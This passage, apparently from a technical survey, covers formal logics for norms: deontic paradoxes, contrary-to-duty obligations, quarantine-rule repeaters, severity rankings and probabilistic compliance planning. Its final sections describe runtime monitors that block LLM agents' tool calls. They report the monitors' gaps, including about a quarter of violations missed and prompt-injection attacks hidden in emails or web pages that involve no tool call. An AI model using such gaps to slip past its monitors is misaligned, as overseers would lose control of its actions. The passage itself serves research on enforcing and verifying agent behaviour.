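Take the Privacy Act without its compensation clause. Its rules are that A is forbidden, C permits A, D is forbidden, and a permission for A permits D. The permissions override the prohibitions. With A, C and D there are eight combinations. In the four that include C, the theorem prover derives permission for A and then for D, so nothing is forbidden. Without C, both prohibitions apply, which makes {A}, {D} and {A, D} bad. The result is:

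G ¬(A ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D) ∧ G ¬(¬A ∧ ¬C ∧ D) ∧ G ¬(A ∧ ¬C ∧ D)

This simplifies to G(¬C → (¬A ∧ ¬D)), which is equivalent to Alechina and Dastani's formula for full compliance. If parliament adds the rule about consent, the author adds it to the defeasible rules and runs the algorithm again. People still have to translate the Act into rules, but the algorithm works out how the rules interact.

The formula has to include the propositions that are false in each bad state. The paper's general formula lists only the true ones. For the bad state {A}, it would give G ¬A, which forbids collecting personal information even with a court order.

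### What the derivation loses

The number of combinations doubles with each proposition. Neufeld and colleagues test their method on a game in which a merchant collects wood and ore in a forest and carries them to market. The game has 29 propositions, which makes about 537 million combinations, although many cannot occur. The algorithm has to run once before training and again whenever the norms change.

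It also handles only maintenance obligations. The formulas it produces describe single states or pairs of consecutive states, so they cannot express a deadline such as ¬due U return for a library book or the Act's requirement to destroy data eventually.

Actions cause further trouble because the labels describe states. A driver at a red light must stop, but the label "red light" does not show whether the driver is stopping, so the basic algorithm marks every red light as a bad state. An extended version describes each action by the facts before and after it. For example, the merchant may pick up wood only if it is not already carrying any, and the extended algorithm writes this as:

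G((at_wood ∧ has_wood) → ¬(at_wood ∧ X at_collected))

This works because picking up the wood is the only way to get from at_wood to at_collected. Neufeld and colleagues then add a rule with the same structure as Section 3 of the Privacy Act: cutting down a tree is permitted if picking up wood is permitted. They describe cutting as a change from at_tree to at_wood. But a merchant that walks from a tree to a neighboring cell that already contains wood makes the same change. If the merchant is carrying wood, the formula forbids this step even though nobody has cut anything down.

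The finished formula also contains no permissions. G(¬C → (¬A ∧ ¬D)) would be the same whether the court order gave a strong permission or the law had no prohibition for people with an order. As with the credit licence, the difference matters if somebody later adds a prohibition, so the defeasible rules have to remain the authoritative version. Some newer logics can express both time and permission, including the deontic temporal equilibrium logic of Soldà and colleagues. It distinguishes an explicit permission from a lack of prohibition, and it can be encoded in LTL for a restricted class of problems.

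Obligations that arise from violations are the most serious loss. In another version of the game, the merchant must avoid dangerous areas but, if it enters one, must negotiate with the bandits by handing over its goods. A formula for full compliance forbids entering dangerous areas, so the merchant can never leave home, because every route out passes through one. Neufeld and colleagues also try keeping only the duty to negotiate. The best route that complies with this formula goes through both dangerous areas, one of which the merchant could have avoided. They chose these routes by hand because the software for enforcing the formulas was not ready, but the fault is in the formulas.

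A normative supervisor, which runs the theorem prover while the agent acts, produced the intended behaviour in this game. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) develops this approach as an alternative to LTL.

Deleting the original duty is also risky when another norm depends on it. If someone deletes the prohibition in Section 1 of the Privacy Act and keeps only the duty to destroy the data, everyone has a weak permission to collect personal information. If "permitted" in Section 3 includes weak permission, everyone may then collect medical information too, the conclusion the lawyers rejected. The problem does not arise if Section 3 requires a strong permission, because only a court order provides one.

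## Stating what is owed after a violation

Suppose someone drops crumbs on the kitchen floor while the cleaning robot is in another room. The norm G roomsClean is now permanently violated, whether the robot vacuums at once or leaves the crumbs there forever. The automaton for the formula has two positions, "satisfied so far" and "violated", and a single dirty step moves it to "violated" for good. Every policy now has probability zero of satisfying the formula, so maximizing this probability does not favor cleaning up.

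Deadlines have the same problem. Once a library book is overdue, ¬due U return is false whether the reader returns the book the next day or never returns it.

Kasenberg and Scheutz get past the stuck automaton by letting the agent ignore a norm for single steps at a cost. Another approach is to state what the agent owes after the violation. A duty of this kind is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, for example that a dirty room must be clean by the next step:

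G(¬roomsClean → X roomsClean)

Adding this formula to the original norm has no effect if the agent has to satisfy both. If the rooms are always clean, the new formula is automatically true, so the conjunction is equivalent to G roomsClean, and a single violation likewise makes it permanently false. Giving the agent only the new formula does guide it after a violation, but then it has no reason to avoid the violation, as happened with the merchant who had only the duty to negotiate with bandits. The agent needs both norms, and the first must remain in force after a breach.

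### The gentle murder

Deontic logicians have a standard test case for such duties. An agent must not kill, but if it kills, it must kill gently. Write k for killing and g for killing gently, and suppose that the agent kills. Standard deontic logic then runs into a contradiction:

1. O ¬k, because killing is forbidden.
2. O g, because the agent kills and whoever kills must do so gently.
3. O k, because killing gently is a way of killing, and the logic makes whatever follows from an obligatory act obligatory too.
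4. ¬O ¬k, because the logic assumes O p → ¬O ¬p.

Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other, although the two norms make sense together. Deleting the assumption behind line 4 does not solve the problem, because the remaining rules still combine O k and O ¬k into an obligation to do the impossible, which implies an obligation to do anything at all. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) call this outcome deontic explosion in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*.

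Researchers have written about such cases for about sixty years. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists proposed solutions, including obligations that change over time, conditional obligation operators, sanctions, and orderings of possible situations.

It is tempting to treat the second norm as an exception to the first, so that the prohibition on killing lapses once the agent kills. But an exception makes an act permissible, and a gentle murder is still a murder. Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, show the difference with a set of rules for holiday cottages:

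- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

A seaside owner with a brown fence has done nothing wrong. An inland owner with a white fence has still broken the first rule, though less badly than one with a brown fence. If the first rule lapsed whenever somebody broke it, no violation would be recorded, and a rule that fines violators could not apply. Logicians call this the drowning problem.

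### Two kinds of negation

In the deontic temporal equilibrium logic of Soldà, Cabalar, Ciabattoni and Neufeld, a norm stays in force after it is violated. This logic extends the one by Cabalar and colleagues to traces. Both build on *answer set programming* (ASP), a rule-based method in which a solver returns the consistent sets of conclusions that follow from a program.

ASP distinguishes two ways of denying something. *Explicit negation*, written ∼p, means that there is evidence that p is false. *Default negation*, written here as "not p", means only that there is no evidence that p is true. Combined with obligation, they separate the two kinds of permission that standard deontic logic runs together:

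| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| O p | p is obligatory |
| O ∼p | p is forbidden |
| ∼O ∼p | p is explicitly permitted (strong permission) |
| not O ∼p | nothing shows that p is forbidden (weak permission) |

Cabalar and colleagues imagine a new neighbour who wants to build a fence but hasn't read the rules. A cautious neighbour builds only if ∼O ∼fence holds, meaning that fences are known not to be forbidden, so she waits. An adventurous one builds if "not O ∼fence" holds, meaning that no prohibition is known, so she starts at once. If she then learns that fences are prohibited, she drops the plan. This new information removes an earlier conclusion, which cannot happen in LTL or standard deontic logic.

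The formal definition uses pairs of traces, H and T. At each step, H contains what is certain, and T contains this plus whatever is assumed by default. T is an answer set if the pair (T, T) satisfies all the formulas and no pair (H, T) with a smaller H does, so every fact and obligation in T needs a reason. A default rule such as G((p ∧ not X ∼p) → X p) makes p persist over time until there is evidence that p is false, so a planning problem need not list everything that an action leaves unchanged.

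### A weaker consistency axiom

The logic replaces O p → ¬O ¬p with a weaker axiom:

G((O p ∧ O ∼p ∧ not p ∧ not ∼p) → ⊥)

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction. An obligation and a prohibition of the same act are inconsistent only while it is unknown whether the act happens. Once that is known, both norms can hold, and the agent has violated the prohibition if the act happens or the obligation if it doesn't.

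For the gentle murder, Soldà and colleagues write G O ∼k for the prohibition, G(k → O g) for the duty to kill gently and G(O g → O k) for the link between the two acts. If the agent kills at step 1, the answer set is this trace:

{O ∼k}, {k, O ∼k, O k, O g}, {O ∼k}, …

At step 1 the agent violates the prohibition, which is still present alongside the duty to be gentle. At step 2 the prohibition applies again, and the agent can comply with it. The logic avoids the stuck automaton by evaluating an obligation at each step instead of once for the whole trace.

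Keeping the violated norm also makes rules easier to combine. The logic can express the colour rule as "if there is a fence and fences are forbidden, the fence must be white". A rule permitting fences by the sea removes the prohibition, so the colour duty no longer applies there. In Hatschka and colleagues' encoding, no answer set may contain both a prohibition and the act it forbids, so the colour rule has to depend on the fence alone. They must therefore write the seaside exception into the colour rule as well.

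A drawback of the weaker axiom is that it allows conflicts unrelated to an earlier violation. Suppose the third cottage rule required a fence by the sea instead of permitting one. The rules would then contradict each other for a seaside owner. The program has no answer set if it doesn't specify whether there is a fence, but it has one once we add either "there is a fence" or "there is no fence". A finished plan usually specifies all such facts, so checking one will show that the owner violates a norm but not that the rules made compliance impossible.

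### Repeaters

The logic still needs a way to express obligations that last. Soldà and colleagues reject applying O to a whole temporal formula, as in "it is obligatory that you pay before the end of January", because paying before the end of January entails paying before the end of every later month. One payment would then fulfil many obligations that nobody imposed, and violations would be impossible to count.

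Instead, they use a *repeater*, a special atom that re-issues an obligation at each step. A repeater Rep has a content α and a set S of stopping conditions, and two rules govern it:

- G(Rep → α): while the repeater is in force, its content holds.
- G((Rep ∧ not S ∧ not X ∼Rep) → X Rep): it carries over to the next step unless a stopping condition holds now or something cancels it at the next step.

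Here "not S" means that none of the stopping conditions holds. For finite traces, the second rule uses a weak form of X that is automatically true at the last step. The two main kinds of lasting duty differ in content and in stopping conditions:

| Duty | Content α | Stops after |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain p until d | O p | d |
| Achieve p by d | (d ∨ p) → O p | d or p |

The maintenance obligation produces O p at every step up to and including the one at which d occurs, whereas the LTL template p W d ends one step earlier. The agent can fulfil or violate each O p separately, and the obligation continues after a violation.

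The achievement obligation produces O p only once, either when the agent does p, which fulfils the duty, or at the deadline, when failing to do p violates it. If the agent never does p and the deadline never arrives, the agent has violated nothing.

### Breaking quarantine

Soldà and colleagues illustrate the logic with pandemic rules:

- **A.** After a positive test, stay in quarantine until a test comes back negative.
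- **B.** If you are already in quarantine when the positive result arrives, report this by the time of the negative one.
- **C.** While you are violating the duty to quarantine, you must not report that you are in quarantine.
- **D.** If you violate the duty to quarantine, pay a fine by the end of the month.

Write "home" for being in quarantine, M(p, d) for the duty to maintain p until d, and A(p, d) for the duty to achieve p by d. The rules become:

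- **A.** G(positive → M(home, negative))
- **B.** G((positive ∧ home) → A(report, negative))
- **C.** G((O home ∧ ∼home) → O ∼report)
- **D.** G((O home ∧ ∼home) → A(pay, month_end))

C and D are both contrary-to-duty obligations. D is also compensatory, like the duty to destroy the data under the Privacy Act.

Consider a person who tests positive at home, goes out the next day, and is still out when a negative result arrives:

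| Step | Facts | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive, home, ∼report | O home (fulfilled) |
| 1 | ∼home, ∼report | O home (violated), O ∼report (fulfilled) |
| 2 | negative, ∼home, ∼report | O home (violated), O ∼report (fulfilled), O report (violated) |
| 3 | pay | O pay (fulfilled) |
| 4 | month_end | none |

At step 0, the positive test starts the repeaters for A and B. The person is at home, which fulfils O home. B's repeater produces no obligation yet, because the person has neither reported nor reached the deadline.

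At step 1, the person goes out. A's repeater is still running, so O home holds, and going out violates it. C now forbids a report, and D starts a repeater for the fine. There is no conflict because B still leaves time to report.

The time runs out at step 2, so B produces O report. C still produces O ∼report, because the person is out and the duty to quarantine also covers this step. If the trace did not specify whether the person reports, the weaker axiom would rule the trace out. The person violates B by not reporting, but would violate C by reporting. The logic can be used to detect this dilemma, but not to choose between the violations. The person could have avoided the dilemma by reporting at step 0 or being back home at step 2.

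The repeaters for A and B stop after step 2, and only the fine remains. Paying the fine at step 3 settles it, so nothing is due at the end of the month.

The person broke quarantine at two steps but paid one fine. Both violations trigger the same atom, A(pay, month_end), which is either true or false and cannot record how many fines are owed. If the person had paid at step 1, the repeater would have stopped and the violation at step 2 would have started it again, so the person would have owed a second fine. Two library loans under one norm merge in the same way, so whoever writes the norm has to name the instances, as in LTL.

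### Ending a duty early

Repeaters also make it possible to cancel a duty before its deadline. When the lockdown ends, the rule G(lockdown_ends → ∼M(home, negative)) blocks the repeater, and the person may leave quarantine at that step. A similar rule cancels the duty to report. However, a positive test at the step where the lockdown ends would both start and cancel the repeater, and the theory would have no answer set. Limiting rule A to positive tests during the lockdown avoids this contradiction.

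Soldà and colleagues add a rule that permits leaving quarantine during an emergency until someone resolves it. They also make rule A defeasible, so that it produces O home only if there is no explicit permission to leave. A person who goes out during the emergency therefore violates nothing and owes no fine. The repeater keeps running during the exception, so if the emergency ends before the negative test, the duty to stay at home returns without a new trigger.

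### Computation and limits

Deciding whether a set of formulas in this logic has an answer set is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the formulas. For LTL, the corresponding problem is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough. The added complexity comes with more expressive power, since the underlying temporal logic can encode *conformant planning*, the search for a plan that is sure to work even though the agent doesn't fully know the initial state.

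Soldà and colleagues also identify a PSPACE-complete fragment. In it, no rule may use the future to derive a conclusion about the present or have alternatives in its conclusion, and rules may not support one another in a circle. The fragment can still express classical planning problems in which preconditions and goals can include obligations, as well as all the examples in their paper.

Programs in the fragment have an LTL encoding of polynomial size. The encoding treats O home as an ordinary proposition and makes it true exactly when some rule produces it. If the only rule for later steps is home → X O home, the encoding contains X O home ↔ home. This is compatible with Neufeld and colleagues' proof that no LTL formula can behave like an obligation, because their proof concerns formulas that are true exactly when the agent complies, and O home can be true while the person is out.

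Šimkus's *A Definitional Fragment of Temporal Equilibrium Logic* (2026) describes another PSPACE-complete fragment of the underlying logic, for finite traces. It allows complex temporal formulas in a rule's conditions as long as they contain no implications. The fragment has no deontic operators, but Soldà and colleagues' translation turns obligations into ordinary atoms, so the fragment could express norms that fit its restrictions.

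Soldà and colleagues provide no implementation, although their translation produces programs for telingo, an existing solver for temporal ASP. Cabalar and Moar's *deolingo* is a working solver for the earlier logic without time. It can produce English explanations of why an obligation holds. It also has a mode that tolerates unresolved dilemmas and reports which act is both obligatory and forbidden, which helps users find a conflict among hundreds of rules. Cabalar and Moar give the temporal version as their main next step.

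The logic covers a single agent, so Rule D can express that someone owes a fine but cannot distinguish the person who broke quarantine from the one who must pay. Soldà and colleagues leave the extension to several agents for future work.

The logic also handles obligations to choose between acts poorly, because it interprets O(p ∨ q) as O p ∨ O q. A guest who must bring dessert or salad is then either obliged to bring dessert or obliged to bring salad. If the guest brings only salad, the duty is fulfilled in one answer set and violated in another. This interpretation does avoid the separate problem of a duty to post a letter entailing a duty to post it or burn it.

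### How severe is the violation?

The person at step 2 of the quarantine example has to violate B or C, and the rules do not specify which is worse. Penalties are a poor guide to severity. In *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues give an example in which a robbery typically brings six months in prison and a murder 25 years. Adding up the penalties would make one murder equivalent to fifty robberies. They therefore specify severity separately from what a violator owes, using a partial order over the norms that ranks some pairs by how severe a violation is and leaves other pairs unranked.

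Their aim is to test *robustness*, meaning whether a system keeps certain properties when its agents comply with only some of the norms. In their example, a drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat guard a restricted area that an unauthorized boat has entered:

1. The drone must monitor the area.
2. If it doesn't, the helicopter must.
3. One of the three must intercept the boat.
4. If none does, one of them must report the boat to headquarters.
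5. The drone must not reveal its location.

Norms 2 and 4 are contrary-to-duty obligations. Violations of norms 3 and 4 are the most severe, followed by those of norm 2 and then those of norms 1 and 5. An aircraft cannot monitor and intercept at the same time, and a drone that intercepts reveals its location.

The method compares possible situations. Situation v is better than situation w if v complies with some norm that w violates, and every norm that only v violates is less severe than that one. A situation's rank is 1 if nothing is better than it, and otherwise one more than the highest rank among the situations that are better. Two of the situations show what severity changes:

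| Situation | Norms violated | Rank with no severity order | Rank with severity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone monitors, boat is reported but not intercepted | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Helicopter monitors, drone intercepts | 1 and 5 | 3 | 3 |

Intercepting the boat violates two norms and letting it go violates only one, so letting it go looks better without the severity order. With the order, intercepting it is better.

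One could produce any ranking of situations using only contrary-to-duty norms that require being in the best group, failing that the next best, and so on. But whoever writes those norms would have to know the ranking in advance, whereas Gasparini and colleagues compute it from the norms and the severity order.

The ranks then limit which situations a model checker, a program that searches a system's reachable states, may pass through. In the example, every situation that violates norm 3 has rank 6 or higher, so a planner who can accept only lesser violations would ask:

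E(rank < 6 U (goal ∧ rank < 6))

The formula is true if some path reaches the goal without reaching rank 6. To test for safety, the designer can replace the goal with a dangerous state. If the formula is then false, lesser violations alone cannot lead to that state. The designer can thus find out which norms the system's safety depends on. An earlier logic that Gasparini and colleagues build on divides transitions only into allowed and forbidden, so it treats revealing the drone's location and losing track of the boat as the same kind of failure.

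The ranks can mislead when the order leaves some norms that cannot be compared. Suppose that violating norm V is more severe than violating norm W, that norms Y and Z are not comparable with either, and that every combination of violations is possible. A situation that violates only V has rank 3, and so does one that violates only Y and Z. A search restricted to situations ranked as less severe than violating V alone would therefore exclude the second situation, although nobody judged Y or Z to be as severe as V.

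The method also requires norms that do not conflict and does not represent deadlines, so it could not represent the quarantine rules as they stand. Its severity order compares individual norms, but some violations are much worse in combination. For example, leaving a ward's door unlocked and leaving its medicine cabinet open may each be minor, but doing both on the same night is not.

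## Checking a plan against its norms

The simplest plan to check is a fixed list of actions in a world where every action has a known result. A program starts from the initial state, applies the actions in order and records which facts are true at each step. It then evaluates every norm on the resulting trace.

Suppose the cleaning robot has two norms:

- Do not vacuum while the child is asleep: G(asleep → ¬vacuum)
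- Clean up any spill before guests arrive: G(spill → (¬guests U clean))

There is a spill in the kitchen, the child wakes at step 2, and guests arrive at step 4. The robot plans to drive to the kitchen, vacuum, switch off and dock, which gives this trace:

{asleep, spill}, {asleep, spill}, {spill, vacuum}, {clean}, {clean, guests}

The first norm holds because no step contains both "asleep" and "vacuum". The second is easiest to check by working backwards. φ U ψ is true at a step if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and φ U ψ is true at the next step. The floor is clean at steps 4 and 3, so ¬guests U clean is true at both. At step 2 the floor is dirty, but there are no guests yet and the formula is true at step 3, so it is true at step 2 as well. The same reasoning applies at steps 1 and 0, so the plan complies with both norms.

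If the guests came at step 2 instead, the formula would be false at that step, and therefore at steps 1 and 0. The program makes one pass over the trace for each operator in the formula, so even long plans take little computation to check.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

A robot in the middle of a task has produced only a *prefix*, the beginning of a trace. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses a standard definition with three verdicts. A prefix satisfies a formula if every infinite continuation makes the formula true, and violates it if every infinite continuation makes it false. Otherwise the verdict is open.

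| Formula | A prefix satisfies it | A prefix violates it |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬injured | never | once someone is injured |
| F docked | once the robot docks | never |
| ¬due U return | once the reader returns the book in time | once the due date comes first |
| G(invoice → F pay) | never | never |

The verdict on the last formula stays open whatever the customer does. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) calls frequent open verdicts the main disadvantage of this approach. For norms, the usual remedy is to add a deadline.

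A checker cannot always determine the verdict on a set of norms from the verdicts on the individual norms. Suppose one norm requires the robot to open a window at some point, and another forbids it from ever opening one. Before the robot acts, neither norm has been satisfied or violated. But no trace satisfies both, so their conjunction is already violated. A checker that tracks each norm separately will not detect this conflict.

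These verdicts are based on every continuation that the logic allows, including ones the system cannot produce. If the robot's battery runs out in the hallway, the verdict on F docked remains "open", although the robot will never move again. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a model of the system to rule out impossible continuations. With the cleaning robot's model, the verdict becomes "violated".

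LTL on finite traces, written LTLf, treats the trace as complete, so every formula is either true or false. This changes what some norms mean:

- F pay is false if the customer has not paid by the last step.
- X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, because there is no next step. The storytelling teddy bear's rule, G(ask_question → X ¬ask_question), is therefore violated whenever a session ends on a question. The weak form of X used for repeaters avoids this.
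- G F φ means only that φ is true at the last step. The version of N4 with strong until, which required the person to keep falling silent, now requires only that the person is silent at the end.

LTLf suits a plan that ends, such as one customer-service conversation. Amjad and colleagues point out that it does not suit a system that is still running, because only the observation of that system is finite, not its execution.

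### All the behaviours of a system

Guests may arrive at different times, so one plan can lead to many traces. A *model checker* tests whether all of them satisfy a formula. It builds an automaton for the formula's negation, runs it in step with a model of the system, and searches for an infinite trace that both allow. Any such trace is a counterexample that shows how the violation occurs. If there is none, every trace in the model satisfies the formula. For the kitchen plan, if the model lets guests arrive at any time, the checker finds a counterexample in which they arrive at step 2.

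Designers often want to know something else, namely whether a set of norms would achieve its purpose if everyone obeyed it. *Normative Temporal Logic* adapts the branching-time logic CTL to this question. It represents a set of norms, η, as a set of forbidden transitions between states, and replaces CTL's "on every path" and "on some path" with two operators:

- O_η G φ is true if φ always holds on every path that uses no forbidden transition.
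- P_η F φ is true if φ eventually holds on at least one such path.

The first operator, written O, describes what compliance guarantees, not what anyone has a duty to do. If a clock in the model strikes every hour, then O_η F strike is true for any η, even though nobody is obliged to make the clock strike.

Knobbout and Dastani (2012), in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, give an example that shows the limits of assuming full compliance. Two trains stand at opposite ends of a tunnel with room for one. Each driver can wait or go, and if both go at once, the trains crash. There are two norms:

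1. The two drivers together must not enter at the same time.
2. The second driver must not wait while the first train has yet to go through.

If everyone complies, the second driver goes and the first waits, so O_η G ¬crash is true. But some agents in any real system may not comply, as Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge point out in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*.

Knobbout and Dastani's logic, an extension of ATL, lets a designer state who complies with which norms. In their example, two trains share a tunnel, and norm 2 requires the second driver to enter it. If she obeys, the first driver can get both trains through safely by waiting for her. The second driver has no such guarantee. Obeying norm 2 puts her at risk because the first driver may enter the tunnel too. The only norm against this applies to the pair and not to him individually. A norm requiring him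 to wait for her would help only if he obeyed it.

Normative Temporal Logic has two other limits. Its norms forbid individual transitions, but a deadline concerns a whole path, so the model's states have to record whether a deadline is running. The forbidden transitions must also leave at least one way out of every state, so the logic cannot represent a situation where every option violates a norm.

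### The maximum probability of compliance

A model checker rejects a plan if even one possible trace violates a norm. When actions have uncertain results, almost every plan fails this test, so it is more useful to find the plan most likely to comply. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) gives a complete method for doing this with any LTL formula, and Kasenberg and Scheutz later built on that method for norms.

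Suppose a robot has to get from its dock to the kitchen without bumping into anyone. It bumps into someone with probability 0.10 on the short route through the hallway and 0.05 on the long route through the living room. After a bump, it continues to the kitchen and stays there.

The first step is to write the formula, G ¬bump ∧ F kitchen. It includes the goal F kitchen because a robot that never left its dock would satisfy the norm G ¬bump with probability 1.

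The second step converts the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, in which each label leads from a given position to exactly one next position. Three positions are enough here: travelling, arrived and violated. The single Rabin pair has Fin = {violated} and Inf = {arrived}.

**3. Combine the automaton with the MDP.** Each state of the *product MDP* is a pair (s, q) of a world state and an automaton position. If an action leads from s to s′ with probability p, it leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the position the automaton reaches from q by reading the label of s′. The kitchen therefore appears twice, as (kitchen, arrived) and (kitchen, violated).

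**4. Find the accepting end components.** An *end component* is a set of product states, with a choice of actions that let the agent stay in the set forever and get from any state in it to any other. It is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains no position from Fin and at least one from Inf. Waiting in (kitchen, arrived) forms an accepting end component, but waiting in (kitchen, violated) forms a non-accepting one. An agent inside an accepting end component can satisfy the formula with probability 1, so the maximum probability of compliance equals the maximum probability of reaching such a component.

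**5. Solve a linear program.** Give each product state s a variable x(s) for this maximum probability. Set x to 1 in the accepting end components and require it to be at least 0 elsewhere. Then minimize the sum of the variables, subject to this constraint for every state s and action a:

x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ by action a, and the sum runs over all possible next states. After a bump, x is 0, so the two routes give:

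- short: x(dock) ≥ 0.90 · 1 + 0.10 · 0 = 0.90
- long: x(dock) ≥ 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 = 0.95

The smallest value that meets both constraints is 0.95, and the long route achieves it.

If the robot may also wait at the dock, waiting adds the constraint x(dock) ≥ x(dock), which always holds with equality. Waiting therefore looks as good as taking the long route, because the robot could still leave later. Kasenberg and Scheutz's policies give every optimal action a nonzero probability, so the robot eventually leaves.

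The same calculation works for several norms joined by ∧, but it treats every violation alike. If the long route carried a 5% risk of injuring someone and the short route a 10% risk of interrupting a phone call, the calculation would still favor the long route.

### Why long horizons make policies tie

The trip to the kitchen ends, but a household robot may work for years. If each step carries a 1% risk of a violation, independent of the others, the chance of having none after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table compares this robot with a more careful one:

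| Steps | 1% risk per step | 0.1% risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 |

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, so the method compares the numbers in the last row. This comparison does not distinguish between the robots, even though one violates its norms ten times as often as the other. In the product MDP, every action has some chance of leading to "violated", so there is no accepting end component. The linear program then returns zero, so every policy is optimal.

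The tie disappears if the robot can finish its work and park without risk. A designer can also maximize the probability of compliance over a fixed period, such as 100 steps, but the robot then has no reason to avoid violations afterward. A third option is to let the robot suspend norms for a penalty, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do.

### What the calculation requires

Converting a formula of length n into a deterministic Rabin automaton can produce on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ positions. In *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018) present a translation with this doubly exponential bound and note that it is asymptotically optimal, so better software cannot remove the worst case. The usual templates for norms need only a few positions each. The number of norms is a more practical worry, because 20 norms with three positions each have about 3.5 billion combinations.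 Each combination could occur with every state of the world, though many of these pairings will be unreachable.

The answer also depends on the model's accuracy. If people use the living room more than the designer thought and the real risk there is 15%, the method will still calculate 0.95 and choose the worse route. Ding and colleagues assume the transition probabilities are known, and suggest obtaining them from experiments.

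They do allow some uncertainty about the labels. A fact such as "the parking spot is free" can have a known probability of being true whenever the robot visits, and the robot reacts to what it finds, but they treat each visit as an independent draw. This is reasonable if conditions change faster than the robot travels, but not if a sleeping child is likely to still be asleep when the robot returns. In such a model, a robot that finds the child asleep could leave, come straight back and have a fresh chance of finding the child awake.

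### Checking tool calls before they run

An agent built on a language model acts through *tool calls*, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Nobody has reliable transition probabilities for such an agent, so several groups check its calls one at a time instead. Their software adds the proposed call to the trace so far and blocks the call if the longer trace would violate a rule.

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write rules about what must come before or after a tool call. For example, before an agent opens an order's details, it must have looked up the customer by email, and the order must belong to that customer. With the rules enforced on retail and airline tasks, the share of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed all the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share it completed while following them all rose from 71.8%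 to 75.2%.

ContrAgent, by Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, uses LTLf itself. Two of its three authors work at Sponsio Labs, the company whose software it grew out of. Its atomic propositions are tests that a program can run on a call without asking a language model, for example:

- Call(refund): the agent is calling the refund tool.
- Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42: the refund is at most $42.
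- Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2: the agent has made at most two transfers.

Each rule is a *contract* with two formulas, an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorization data, and the guarantee describes what the agent must then do. If the assumption fails, the agent is not at fault. A language model drafts the formulas from a policy document, and the software translates them back into English for people to review.

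ContrAgent blocks a call only if the call would make a violation permanent. It then removes the call from the trace and sends the agent a message, for example that it must check the policy before issuing a refund. No prefix of a trace can violate a guarantee such as G(refund → F confirm), so ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding duties when the session ends and records a violation if they remain undone.

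The formulas show that translation errors survive into recent systems. Xiao and colleagues describe one contract as requiring reconfirmation before the agent sends anything after reading untrusted content. They print it as:

(¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send

This formula has no condition on reading, so it forbids sending before the first confirmation even if the agent has read nothing suspicious. After that confirmation, it allows all sending, however much untrusted content the agent reads later. The formula G(read → (¬send W confirm)) is closer to the English wording of the norm.

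### What enforcement does to task success

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains including banking, healthcare and libraries. Some tasks ask for something the written procedure permits and others for something it forbids. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, with 40 tasks per domain:

| Setting | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks not blocked |
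|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 68% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 6% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 2% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 2% |

The prompt and the second model prevented most violations, but they also stopped the agent from doing much of what the procedure allowed. ContrAgent lowered task success by one percentage point on average. In healthcare, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent gave up after being blocked, although it was allowed to try again. On tasks with only one or two constraints, success fell from 93% to 78%.

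With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the procedure in the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. ContrAgent bases its verdicts on the trace, so they don't depend on whether the model complies. Task success still depends on the model, and it fell to 68%.

When Xiao and colleagues ran the same contracts over 5,435 recorded traces that broke the procedures, the contracts caught about 75% of them, so the 98% is not the share of all violations that the contracts can detect. The researchers attribute the misses to rules that the contracts don't cover. Some harms also don't come from a tool call. In recordings of attacks that hide instructions in an email or web page, ContrAgent lowered the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, and in 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious call.

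How the software responds to a violation matters too. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared two responses on workflows that required up to 50 tool calls. One blocked a call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it, which improved compliance for five of seven models. The other ended the run after three violations of the same rule. This was the worst setting for four of the seven models, because an agent cannot recover after its run has ended.

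Intervening earlier may avoid some of these blocks. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tests a monitor that estimates the probability of a violation within the next three steps and intervenes when the risk is too high. The monitor lowered violation rates in three environments without significantly reducing task performance.

### Dead ends and verified plans

Checking contracts one by one can lead an agent into a dead end. Suppose a shop has these two rules, and the agent makes one call per step:

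- G(cancel → X refund): after cancelling an order, issue the refund immediately.
- ¬refund W approve: issue no refund before an approval.

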